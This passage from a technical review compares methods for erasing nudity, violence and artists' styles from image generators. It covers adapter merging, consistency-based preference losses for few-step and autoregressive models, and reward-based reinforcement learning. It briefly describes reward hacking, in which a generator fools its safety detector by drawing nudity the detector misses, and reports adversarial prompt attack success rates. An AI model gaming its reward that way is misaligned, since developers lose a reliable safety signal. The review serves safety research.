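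Liu and colleagues do not make clear what counts as a neuron. A rank-4 adapter reduces its input to four numbers, then expands them to a full-sized output. Each output position feeds the same part of the network in every adapter, so positions can be compared across adapters. The four intermediate numbers have no natural order, so the first one in the violence adapter may not correspond to the first one in the nudity adapter. Selecting neurons by output position is therefore easier to justify, although the combined change may be too complex for a rank-4 adapter to represent.

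### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with ESD-u, UCE and SLD, giving these three methods either the seven category names or all 723 concepts. SLD, from the *Safe Latent Diffusion* paper, steers each image away from unsafe content during generation without changing the model's weights. The table shows the inappropriate probability on CoProV2's test prompts, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, which has 932 human-written prompts. FID and CLIP score were measured using 3,000 harmless COCO captions.

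| Method | Targets | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 names | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 7 names | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 7 names | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| SLD | 723 concepts | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 723 concepts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
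| UCE | 723 concepts | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 723 concepts | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard clearly beats all three methods when they get only the category names. But a name such as "illegal" contains very little information about what to remove, while AlignGuard learned from 15,690 pairs.

With all 723 concepts, UCE scores lower than AlignGuard on CoProV2 and ESD-u comes close, but both models are broken. UCE's CLIP score of 3.06 means that its images have almost nothing to do with their prompts. It produces few unsafe scenes because it produces few recognisable scenes of any kind. The classifiers still flag 25% of its images on I2P, which suggests that their labels for garbled images mean little, whether safe or unsafe. This collapse is consistent with the UCE paper's own tests, where erasing 500 artists' styles did real damage.

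These results show that the two erasers cannot handle a list of 723 concepts in one model. AlignGuard can, but it both trains on images and divides the concepts among seven adapters, so the results don't show that training on images is the reason. Training ESD-u as seven adapters, one per category, and then merging them would separate the two explanations.

AlignGuard's score of 0.07 is close to the lowest meaningful score, because the classifiers flag 6% of images from harmless COCO captions. The versions with rank 8 and rank 16 adapters scored 0.03, which is below that rate. Their images for unsafe prompts may have become blander than ordinary scenes, which would be consistent with their worse FID.

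### Prompts and concepts outside the training set

Liu and colleagues also made 8,000 prompts for 200 concepts that are not in CoProV2. AlignGuard lowered the inappropriate probability on these from 0.41 to 0.06. This 85% reduction is close to the 86% on CoProV2, but the reduction on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion was only 69%. (The paper's discussion gives the I2P score as 0.08, but that is the figure for SDXL.) The adapters therefore seem to work better on new concepts than on prompts that people wrote. If a language model wrote the new prompts, as it did for CoProV2, they probably resemble the training prompts in style.

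The method also worked on other models, lowering the score on CoProV2 from 0.51 to 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 for SDXL.

The conference version of the paper adds a comparison with DUO, which Liu and colleagues trained separately for violence and for nudity, using its official code. On CoProV2's violent prompts, DUO's violence model lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.25, compared with 0.09 for AlignGuard. On the sexual prompts, DUO's nudity model lowered it only from 0.54 to 0.42, compared with 0.07. The nudity model's surprisingly poor result may be partly because the score counts an image as unsafe if Q16 flags it, and Q16 can flag a clothed figure in a sexual or disturbing scene, which DUO's nudity pairs do not train the model to avoid. DUO's violence model scored better on the sexual prompts (0.29) than its nudity model, which is easier to explain if much of the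 score reflects something other than bare skin. The violence model also changed ordinary images more, raising FID to 76.87.

### Outside checks on ordinary images

Liu and colleagues asked 23 volunteers to rate images from 70 prompts, half of them unsafe. The volunteers rated AlignGuard above the other erasers for avoiding offensive content and for following harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, they also slightly preferred it to the unedited model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the pleasing look of the safe training images.

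Two other groups found more damage. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, measured FID on their own sample of 3,000 COCO captions. AlignGuard raised it from 32.34 to 38.82 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, more than five times the increase Liu and colleagues report. ESD-u raised it only to 34.41, although its CLIP score was much lower than AlignGuard's. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which rewrites risky prompts and leaves the generator unchanged. They probably copied their safety scores for AlignGuard, SLD, ESD-u and UCE from the AlignGuard paper, since the scores are identical, so only their image-quality figures provide an independent check.

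*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed test called TIFA, which checks images generated from about 4,000 prompts against more than 25,000 questions, such as how many objects there are or what colour they have. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AlignGuard lowered the share of correct answers from 79.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy fell most on questions about actions, from 72.3% to 66.9%, and rose slightly on counting. The overall loss of about three points is modest, and the safety method that Yousaf and colleagues propose lost slightly more on the same model. But many of AlignGuard's training pairs change the action, as when a fight becomes a celebration, so the training may have affected how the model draws people's actions in general.

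### Does merging explain the improvement?

Liu and colleagues trained a single adapter on all seven categories to compare with the merged adapter. The single adapter's scores ranged from 0.16 for sexual content to 0.22 for violence and self-harm. These scores average 0.20, although the paper lists the average as 0.16. The merged adapter scored between 0.04 and 0.09 in every category.

This is a large difference, but it may not come only from specialisation. The seven adapters together have seven times as many weights as a single adapter and received 14,000 steps of training, 2,000 each. Liu and colleagues do not report giving the single adapter extra capacity or training to match. Capacity seems to matter, since doubling the rank from 4 to 8 in their experiments more than halved AlignGuard's score. A single rank-28 adapter trained for 14,000 steps would be a fairer comparison.

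The merged adapter also beat each specialist in its own category. The self-harm adapter alone left 25% of self-harm images flagged, compared with 7% after merging. Avoiding interference cannot explain this, because an adapter used alone has nothing to interfere with it. Co-Merge favours the adapter with the largest output at each neuron, so the merged adapter may simply change the model more than any of its parts does. Multiplying one specialist's weights by a constant above 1 would show how much of the gain comes from the size of the change.

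Liu and colleagues also tried four existing ways to merge the same adapters:

| Method | How it merges | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | Reorders neurons so that they correspond, then averages | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | Adds the changes together | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | Averages the weights | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
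| TIES | Drops small changes and resolves conflicting signs, then combines | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | Takes each neuron from one adapter | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

They conclude that Co-Merge consistently outperforms the others. It blocks the most unsafe content, but Model Soups and Git Re-Basin leave ordinary images closer to the unedited model's. The size of the change may matter too, since averaging dilutes each adapter's contribution, while adding seven full-sized changes wrecks the model. A sum scaled between these two sizes might do about as well as Co-Merge, but the paper does not test one.

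Co-Merge's results hardly depend on the number of prompts. With 10 prompts instead of 100, the inappropriate probability was 0.08 instead of 0.07, and the CLIP score improved to 33.35. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but 10 prompts provide only one or two per category, which is little evidence about which neurons serve which category. The votes may mainly identify the adapter with the largest weights at each neuron, which a developer could find without running any prompts.

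### Data and β

AlignGuard's safety did not improve steadily with more training data. With only a tenth of CoProV2, it scored 0.10, better than the single adapter trained on the full dataset. If the smaller run also used merged adapters, this would suggest that dividing the categories matters more than adding pairs. However, that run had a low CLIP score, so some of its apparent safety may come from ignoring the prompt.

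The conference version also reports β, which the earlier version omitted. Liu and colleagues used 5,000. Raising it to 6,000 blocked less unsafe content but improved FID, the same trade-off as in DUO. However, a β of 5,000 gave an inappropriate probability of 0.16 on CoProV2 in this test, compared with 0.07 in the main results. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the use of a single adapter.

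### Merging before release or combining during generation

*Z-Erase* (2026), which erases concepts from single-stream diffusion transformers (a newer type of generator), also merges separately trained adapters without further training. It restricts each adapter's changes to a limited part of the network's weights, where changes for different concepts are reportedly nearly perpendicular and so interfere little with each other. This is a weaker assumption than Co-Merge's, because two changes can affect the same neurons and still be perpendicular.

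*DyME* (2025) argues against merging into a fixed adapter. It trains adapters under constraints that keep them from overlapping and combines the relevant ones during generation, so an operator can change the list of erased concepts without retraining. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection for an open model because anyone with the weights can leave the adapters out.

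## Adapting the loss to few-step and autoregressive generators

The losses described so far were designed for diffusion models that remove noise over 50 to 100 steps. Many newer generators are either few-step distilled models, which approximate a slower model's output in about one to eight steps, or autoregressive models, which build a picture one small patch at a time, much as a language model generates text. Both kinds can produce nudity, and researchers have changed the loss, the preference pairs or both for these generators.

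### Why the noise error may mislead

Distillation can pass on unsafe content to a few-step model. Patel and colleagues found that a few-step version of DreamShaper produced more nudity than its base model, although a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they distilled themselves was no worse than the original. Few-step models also come close to the final image almost at once, while their base models keep changing the image over many steps.

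Diffusion-DPO judges an image by how well the model predicts the noise in it. In an ordinary diffusion model, this is equivalent to judging how well the model predicts the image itself. Removing the predicted noise from the noisy image $x_t$ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

$$F_\theta(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

By the noising formula, the estimate misses the true image by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$. Squaring this gives Patel and colleagues' lemma:

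$$\lVert x_0 - F_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

At any one timestep the two errors differ only by a constant factor, so an update that lowers one also lowers the other.

A latent consistency model (LCM), a common kind of few-step model, mixes some of the noisy input into its output:

$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,F_\theta(x_t)$$

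The coefficients $c_{\text{skip}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ vary with the timestep so that the model returns its input unchanged when there is no noise. Unless $c_{\text{skip}}$ is 0 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 1, the error in the predicted noise is not proportional to the error in the image. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, a model that predicted the noise perfectly would still output a noisy image. Patel and colleagues conclude that the noise error no longer reflects the image the model would produce.

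This argument probably matters less in practice than in theory. The widely used Diffusers library defaults to $c_{\text{skip}} = 0.25/((10t)^2 + 0.25)$, which is already below 0.00001 at timestep 20 of 1,000. At almost every noise level, the output is therefore almost entirely $F_\theta$, and the two errors are very nearly proportional.

Patel and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the coefficients. Distillation trains a few-step model to predict nearly the same picture from every noise level, and neither the noise error nor the image error measures whether it still does after unlearning. In an illustrated example on SD-Turbo, unlearning was ineffective with both errors. This result fits the second argument better than the first, because switching to the image error should have solved a problem that came only from the mixing.

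Classifier-free guidance magnifies prompt-dependent changes, so its absence may also explain part of Diffusion-DPO's weakness on few-step models. Patel and colleagues switched it off in all their tests, as is common with these models. Testing Diffusion-DPO on an ordinary model without guidance would show how much this contributes. Even so, Diffusion-DPO at a $\beta$ of 100 removed more than 90% of nudity detections on two of the three few-step models.

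### From image error to consistency error

CePU measures how closely the model's predictions agree at two nearby noise levels, $t$ and $t-k$, where $k$ is 20 out of 1,000 timesteps. Each update mixes a clean image with the same noise sample at both levels, and the model predicts the clean image from each mixture. The squared difference between the two predictions is the consistency error. Training lowers this error for the safe image and raises it for the unsafe one, relative to the reference model.

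The link to DPO starts from the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to an image. Patel and colleagues assume that each model's probability for the clean image, given the noisy one, is a Gaussian centred on its prediction. They call this a coarse approximation, but Diffusion-DPO makes the same one. The log-ratio is then

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big[\lVert x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert x_0 - f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

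The next move is to divide the range from no noise to level $t$ into $m$ steps, $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = t$. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in a model's prediction across step $j$:

$$\delta_j = f(x_{t_j}) - f(x_{t_{j-1}})$$

At zero noise the model returns the true image, so adding up the changes gives the whole error, $f(x_t) - x_0 = \sum_j \delta_j$. Squaring this sum produces two kinds of term:

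$$\lVert f(x_t) - x_0\rVert^2 = \sum_{j}\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$$

CePU keeps the squares and drops the products. Each square is a consistency error, and one pair of adjacent noise levels is enough to calculate it. Each product combines two different steps, so a single pair of noise levels is not enough. With 50 steps, there are 50 squares and 1,225 products.

Patel and colleagues say this makes their reward a "heuristic surrogate", and they give an example where it has the wrong sign. In the example, there are two steps and each picture is a single number. The reference model's changes are 0 and 1, so its image error is 1. The trained model's changes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so its image error is 0. But its squares add up to 2, against 1 for the reference model, so CePU's reward indicates that the image has become less likely when it has become more likely.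 The sign is guaranteed to be right only if twice the change in the products is smaller than the change in the squares.

Dropping these products matters more for the unsafe image than for the safe one. Patel and colleagues prove that the image error is at most $m\sum_j\lVert\delta_j\rVert^2$, so shrinking every step forces the error on the safe image down. There is no matching lower bound, so enlarging the steps does not force the error on the unsafe image up. In principle, a model could satisfy the loss while predicting an unsafe picture exactly. Patel and colleagues justify the reward by its results in unlearning tests. Calculating the dropped products for a sample of training images would show how often the signs disagree.

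Jensen's inequality then replaces the sum over steps with one randomly chosen step, as in Diffusion-DPO. Let $\Delta^{C}(x_t)$ be the trained model's consistency error minus the reference model's, with the unsafe prompt $c^-$ for both images. The loss has a familiar form:

$$L_{\text{C-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\Delta^{C}(x_t^+) - \Delta^{C}(x_t^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Gradients flow only through the trained model's prediction at the higher noise level, and its prediction at the lower noise level serves as a fixed target. Each pair takes eight passes through a network, compared with four for Diffusion-DPO. The two errors have different scales, so a $\beta$ of 500 does not have the same effect in CePU as in DUO.

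### The retention term

Like Diffusion-DPO, this loss depends only on a gap, so CePU adds a term that ties the model directly to the original:

$$L_{\text{ret}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x_t^+, c^+) - f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-k}^+, c^+)\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{CePU}} = L_{\text{C-DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{ret}}$$

The retention term pairs the safe image with its safe prompt $c^+$. Its target is the original model's prediction from slightly less noise, so the loss is small but nonzero even for an unedited model. The term therefore trains the model both to keep its old output and to stay consistent across noise levels. It covers scenes with clothed people when the concept being removed is nudity, and portraits of an unnamed man or woman when it is a celebrity.

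DUO's output-preserving term is riskier in a few-step model, because in one-step generation the prediction from pure noise is the finished image. Computing the term with the unsafe prompt trains a one-step model to keep generating the unsafe image.

Patel and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on DreamShaper V7. Larger values preserved other images better but removed less of the target. They chose 100 for celebrities, where removal was nearly complete with little damage, and 10 for nudity. They selected these values using Angelina Jolie, Brad Pitt and the I2P prompts, which all appear in their main comparisons too, so those comparisons may slightly favour CePU.

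CePU differs from Diffusion-DPO in both its error measure and its retention term, so either could explain a better result. Training Diffusion-DPO with an equivalent retention term would separate their effects.

### Sampling steps, cost and the order of work

Patel and colleagues tested whether CePU depends on the number of sampling steps by generating images from SD-Turbo in one, two and four steps, using I2P prompts and several values of $\beta$. CePU kept a good balance between removing nudity and preserving other images even with a single step, which is demanding because no later step can correct an unsafe first prediction.

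Training takes about 15 minutes on one A5000 GPU, and the other preference losses took no longer. The larger saving comes from editing the few-step model directly instead of unlearning first and distilling afterwards. Patel and colleagues compared the two orders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using DUO for the version that unlearned first:

| Model | Nudity detections on I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
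| Original | 291 | 0.31660 |
| Original, then DUO | 21 | 0.31271 |
| Original, then DUO, then distillation | 20 | 0.30258 |
| Distilled, no unlearning | 290 | 0.30235 |
| Distilled, then CePU | 19 | 0.30232 |

The results are practically the same. Distillation took 24 hours on four A5000 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, nearly 400 times the GPU time of CePU. CePU saves that compute for anyone who already has a few-step model. A developer who has yet to distil the model must run distillation anyway, and unlearning first adds only about 15 minutes.

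Patel and colleagues were also concerned that unlearning might not survive distillation. In their test it did, with 21 nudity detections before distillation and 20 after. However, they tested only one concept in one run and used ordinary prompts, which would not have revealed nudity that only an attack could recover.

CePU also works on SD-Turbo, where it reduced nudity detections from 876 to 6. SD-Turbo is not a consistency model. Its developers distilled it using score distillation, in which the slower model guides the faster one, and an adversarial loss, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Patel and colleagues suggest that the consistency error captures something general about few-step models. It may also capture something about diffusion models more broadly, since any of them can make predictions from two noise levels. Running CePU on the undistilled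 Stable Diffusion 1.5 would show whether its advantage is specific to few-step models.

### Other preference losses for few-step models

Pairwise sample optimization (PSO; Miao et al., 2025) tunes few-step models to human preferences. It scores an image by the probability of the denoising steps that lead to it. PSO can compute this probability for a latent consistency model (LCM) because the LCM's sampler predicts a clean image at each step and then adds fresh noise, so the next noisy image follows a Gaussian distribution centered on a scaled copy of the prediction.

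PSO was not designed for unlearning, but Patel and colleagues trained it on their nudity pairs, with the same $\beta$ of 100 as Diffusion-DPO:

| Model | PSO: fall in detections | PSO: LPIPS | Diffusion-DPO: fall in detections | Diffusion-DPO: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper V8 | 94.94% | 0.107 | 91.67% | 0.077 |
| DreamShaper V7 | 95.30% | 0.065 | 88.06% | 0.044 |
| SD-Turbo | 83.68% | 0.090 | 93.15% | 0.157 |

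On every model, the loss that removed more nudity also changed harmless images more. The two losses may be at different points on a similar trade-off. Fitting the loss to the few-step sampler is therefore not enough to make unlearning more precise.

PSO needs a sequence of random steps, which a generator that turns noise into a picture in one pass does not have. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, avoid the problem by estimating probabilities from samples. For each prompt, they generate $N$ images with the trained model and $N$ with the reference model. An image counts as probable under a model if many of that model's samples resemble it:

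$$\hat p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_h\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features, and $k_h$ is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two such lists, with width $h$. The method puts these estimates directly into the original DPO loss, and training then moves the generated samples towards the preferred image and away from the dispreferred one. The method needs only samples, so it suits any generator that produces them quickly.

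Lee and colleagues proved that their loss converges to the DPO loss as the number of samples grows. But the required number rises steeply with the number of features, so the proof guarantees little at sample sizes that are practical for images. In a one-dimensional test with a known right answer, four kinds of few-step generator came very close to it. On SDXL-Turbo and another few-step version of SDXL, FestDPO beat PSO in automatic preference scores and human ratings.

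They did not test unlearning, where closely matched pairs could cause difficulty. A nude figure and the same figure dressed may have similar features, especially if the network responds mainly to the scene and pose. The estimated probabilities would then be almost equal, leaving little training signal. Features from a network that clearly separates the two, such as a nudity detector, might work better.

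### DUO on Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 is a many-step diffusion model, but it uses a transformer in place of the older network and predicts the difference between the noise and the image, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise alone. This change in target is easier to handle in Diffusion-DPO than few-step generation is. At each timestep, an error in the predicted difference is proportional to the errors in the noise and the image, so only the weights on the timesteps change.

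Park and colleagues report that DUO also removed nudity from this model, with the same range of $\beta$ as before. The model's FID on COCO captions was 21.83 before unlearning, 21.26 afterwards with a $\beta$ of 500, and 20.49 with a $\beta$ of 250. A lower FID is nominally better, but there is no obvious reason why unlearning nudity would improve everyday pictures. The lower $\beta$, which unlearns more strongly, produced the larger change, so training probably shifted the model's general style in a way that happened to bring its images closer to the COCO photographs.

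The new design also removes one of DUO's safeguards, which was to leave the cross-attention layers untrained. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers. Words and image regions exchange information in the same attention layers, and Park and colleagues do not explain which layers they trained. Their result shows that the loss works on a transformer, but it does not show that the change is as independent of the prompt's wording as it was with the earlier design.

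### Generators that build an image token by token

An autoregressive generator first divides a picture into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a token, an entry in a fixed visual vocabulary. It then predicts the tokens $q_1, \dots, q_N$ in order, each from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p(q_{1:N}\mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)$$

The model gives every factor in this product, so the probability of an image is exact, and the original DPO loss applies without noise-prediction errors or Jensen's inequality. However, *VCE* (Han, Gong et al., 2025) reports that plain DPO made training collapse on LlamaGen, an open autoregressive generator. Its method, visual contrast exploitation (VCE), changes both the loss and the preference pairs.

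They attribute the collapse to the sum over tokens. The log-probability of an image adds up hundreds or thousands of terms, which makes the gradient vary widely. With two images of 1,024 tokens each and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the sigmoid's argument rises from 0 to about 2 if every token in the safe image becomes 1% more likely and every token in the unsafe one 1% less likely. Reversing these changes lowers it to about −2. Tiny changes in token probabilities can therefore move a pair between having little weight in the gradient and having a lot.

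VCE divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its image:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{N^+}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid \tilde c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+\mid \tilde c)} - \frac{\beta}{N^-}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid \tilde c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-\mid \tilde c)}\right)\right]$$

In language models, this averaging corrects for differences in answer length, but images of the same size all have the same number of tokens, so here it is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by that number. Plain DPO with a $\beta$ about a thousand times smaller might have been just as stable. Han and colleagues do not give their value of $\beta$, so it is unclear whether they tried this.

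During training, VCE randomly drops words, or pieces of words, from the prompt, and $\tilde c$ in the formula is the incomplete prompt that results. When the word for the unwanted concept is missing, the model has to learn the difference from the images. DUO leaves its cross-attention layers untrained for the same purpose, but LlamaGen has no such layers.

SDEdit can't be applied directly to an autoregressive generator, which has no partly noised image to start from. Han and colleagues also argue that such editing is better suited to local changes, such as adding clothes, than to removing an artist's style from a whole picture. They instead generate an image of the unwanted concept and use a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to caption it without mentioning that concept. LlamaGen then generates the safe image from the caption. They made 800 pairs for each category.

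These pairs match less closely than SDEdit's, because a caption describes what is in a picture but not its exact layout. They may still match better than pairs made with AlignGuard's rewritten prompts, since the caption is based on the unsafe image and can mention details missing from its prompt. For objects, Han and colleagues skipped the captions and generated every preferred image from the prompt "a picture", so the two images in each pair have little in common.

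The parts of the method were tested by removing the styles of Rembrandt and Andy Warhol. In the table, "target" is the CLIP similarity between a phrase describing the removed artist's style and images generated from prompts that name that artist, so lower is better. "Others" is how well images in other artists' styles match their prompts, so higher is better.

| Training | Rembrandt: target | Rembrandt: others | Warhol: target | Warhol: others |
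|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 25.77 | 28.34 | 27.24 | 27.37 |
| Plain DPO | 21.34 | 27.30 | 25.14 | 27.94 |
| DPO with dropped words | 21.29 | 27.73 | 24.43 | 27.27 |
| Full VCE | 20.25 | 26.85 | 21.74 | 26.92 |
| Full VCE, preferred images from an empty prompt | 18.38 | 24.58 | 21.93 | 25.18 |

Dropping words made only a small difference. Averaging over tokens removed more of both styles and preserved the others slightly less well, which is the expected effect of a lower $\beta$. Plain DPO did not collapse in these runs, perhaps because they lasted only 30 updates, compared with 500 for nudity.

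The last row is clearer evidence for matched pairs. When the preferred images came from an empty prompt and were unrelated to the unsafe ones, the score for other styles fell by about two points. AlignGuard's black frame caused similar damage in a diffusion model, so the benefit of pairing images that share content does not seem to depend on the type of generator.

The object results are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues removed five objects in turn and used CLIP to sort the images into the same five classes, so random guessing would score 20%. On average, VCE lowered accuracy on the removed object to 15% and left the others at 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to answer the unwanted prompt with images generated from an empty prompt, scored 23% and 84%. A classifier with only five options cannot distinguish a sensible replacement from a meaningless picture, and Han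 and colleagues' examples suggest that fine-tuning often produced meaningless pictures. With VCE, accuracy on the other objects stayed above 93% after removing cars, cats or deer, but fell to 64% after removing dogs and 62% after removing horses.

For nudity, VCE reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 269 to 46, or by 82.9%. CRE, which edits the model's internal features during generation, left 47, but 34 of those were of exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. Most of VCE's remaining detections were of body parts common to both sexes. Han and colleagues show examples of the effect on other content but do not measure how nudity removal changed ordinary images.

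Han and colleagues also applied VCE to FLUX.1 [dev], a transformer-based diffusion model, where detections fell from 605 to 190. EraseAnything, an eraser made for this type of model, left 199, and an adapted version of ESD left 506. FLUX.1 does not predict discrete image tokens, so the token-averaged loss has no direct equivalent there, and they do not explain what replaced it. Only VCE's method of making pairs clearly carries over, since it needs just a generator and a captioning model.

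## Training on a reward score instead of fixed pairs

All the preference losses described so far train on images that someone selected before training. A developer with a good detector can skip this selection. The generator produces images during training, a scorer based on the detector rates them, and each update makes high-scoring images more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which DPO was designed to avoid.

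### From a score to an update

Let $r(x_0,c)$ be the score of a finished image. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a 2023 method on which much of this work builds, raises the average score by following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

Each denoising step is a random draw from a Gaussian, so the model can calculate its probability. The update makes each step that led to an image more likely, in proportion to the image's score. The program records the actual path to each image, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to approximate a path the model might have taken. The scorer can be any program that returns a number. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* that this allows training on goals that have no usable gradient, such as compliance with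 safety guidelines.

The method avoids the work of building pairs and trains on what the model currently produces. If a model stops generating nude photographs but still generates nude paintings, a detector that recognises the paintings will keep giving them low scores, whereas a fixed set of photographs gives no signal about them.

Training on a reward score requires sampling images, which takes a lot of compute. Generating one image to score takes 50 denoising steps, or 100 network passes with classifier-free guidance, whereas Diffusion-DPO needs four passes for a pair. Another problem is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by drawing nudity that the detector misses. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that optimizing rewards directly risks both reward hacking and overfitting.

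### Crediting the intermediate steps

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, use about the simplest reward possible:

$$r(x_0) = 1 - p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_0)$$

Here $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the probability of unsafe content according to a public detector. A single score for 50 steps is a noisy signal, because the step that settled the pose gets the same credit as the step that sharpened a leaf. Their method, CGRU, therefore trains a second network, the critic $V(x_t,c,t)$, to predict the final score from a half-finished picture. The score in the DDPO gradient is then replaced by the advantage:

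$$A_t = r(x_0) - V(x_t,c,t)$$

Suppose the finished image scores 0.9. If the critic predicted 0.3 at an early, noisy stage, the step taken there has a weight of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Later, when clothing is visible and the critic predicts 0.85, the weight is only 0.05. Subtracting the prediction makes the gradient estimate less variable without changing its average.

The weights still don't single out the step that mattered. If ten uneventful steps come before the clothing appears, each of them also gets a weight of 0.6. Comparing the critic's predictions before and after each step would isolate the important one, but only if the critic were accurate. In a test with 20 object classes, it classified noisy images correctly 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a version that didn't receive the timestep. CGRU learned faster than plain DDPO on a reward for attractive images, but Vysotskyi and colleagues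 didn't compare them on unlearning, so how much the critic contributes there is unknown.

For nudity, CGRU fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts made by captioning a public collection of safe and unsafe images. NudeNet then made 40 detections on images generated from I2P prompts, compared with 123 for ESD, 182 for UCE and 743 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet did not supply the reward, so the low count cannot come only from exploiting flaws in the reward score. But the total overstates CGRU's advantage over some methods. MACE left 111 detections, of which 75 were feet, bellies and armpits. For exposed female breasts, the two methods were almost equal, with 17 detections for CGRU and 16 for MACE. An automated prompt attack succeeded on 9.67% of prompts against CGRU and 76.05% against ESD.

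CGRU has no retention term. In separate tests on objects, it removed the target from 95.37% of images, but a classifier recognised other objects only 81.64% of the time. SalUn, a 2024 erasure method, removed the target from 86.91% of images, and other objects were recognised 96.35% of the time.

Vysotskyi and colleagues concede that CGRU may "re-route generation pathways" instead of erasing the concept from the model. The reward depends only on the finished image, so it cannot be used to tell which of the two happened. Many of the training captions also mention nudity, so the model could learn to associate its new behaviour with those words, as it could when a preference loss uses the unsafe prompt.

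### What a detector leaves out

A nudity detector gives the same top score to a clothed woman in a forest, an empty forest and a brick wall. Training on matched pairs rules out the wall, because the safe image in each pair still contains the woman and the forest. A developer who trains on a reward has to add a separate term to preserve whatever should stay in the image.

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, tested such a term on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using DDPO. A captioning model describes each generated image, a filter deletes the words for nudity, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the remaining caption. A second CLIP comparison, with a fixed phrase about a clothed person, completes the term. They trained one version on the detector's score alone and another on the CLIP term alone:

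| Reward | Safe images after 10 epochs | Safe images after 50 epochs | CLIP score after 10 epochs | CLIP score after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 90.76% | 96.13% | 31.05 | 29.84 |
| CLIP term only | 91.94% | 93.89% | 31.15 | 31.01 |

Training with the detector alone removed more nudity but gradually made the model worse at following ordinary prompts. With both terms, 97.96% of the images generated from I2P's sexual prompts were safe after 60 epochs, and the CLIP score on harmless captions was 30.79.

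ForceForget learns from a score computed from images but changes only how the cross-attention layers process the prompt, so the training does not ensure that the model loses the visual features. ESD-u does the reverse, learning from a word but changing the layers outside cross-attention. Han and Li found that some harmless images were degraded, and they note that reinforcement learning can push a model towards a cartoon-like style.

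### Comparing several images from one prompt

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and each image's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 get advantages of 1.30, 0.65, −0.97 and −0.97. Training weights every denoising step by its image's advantage and caps changes in probability to keep the updates small.

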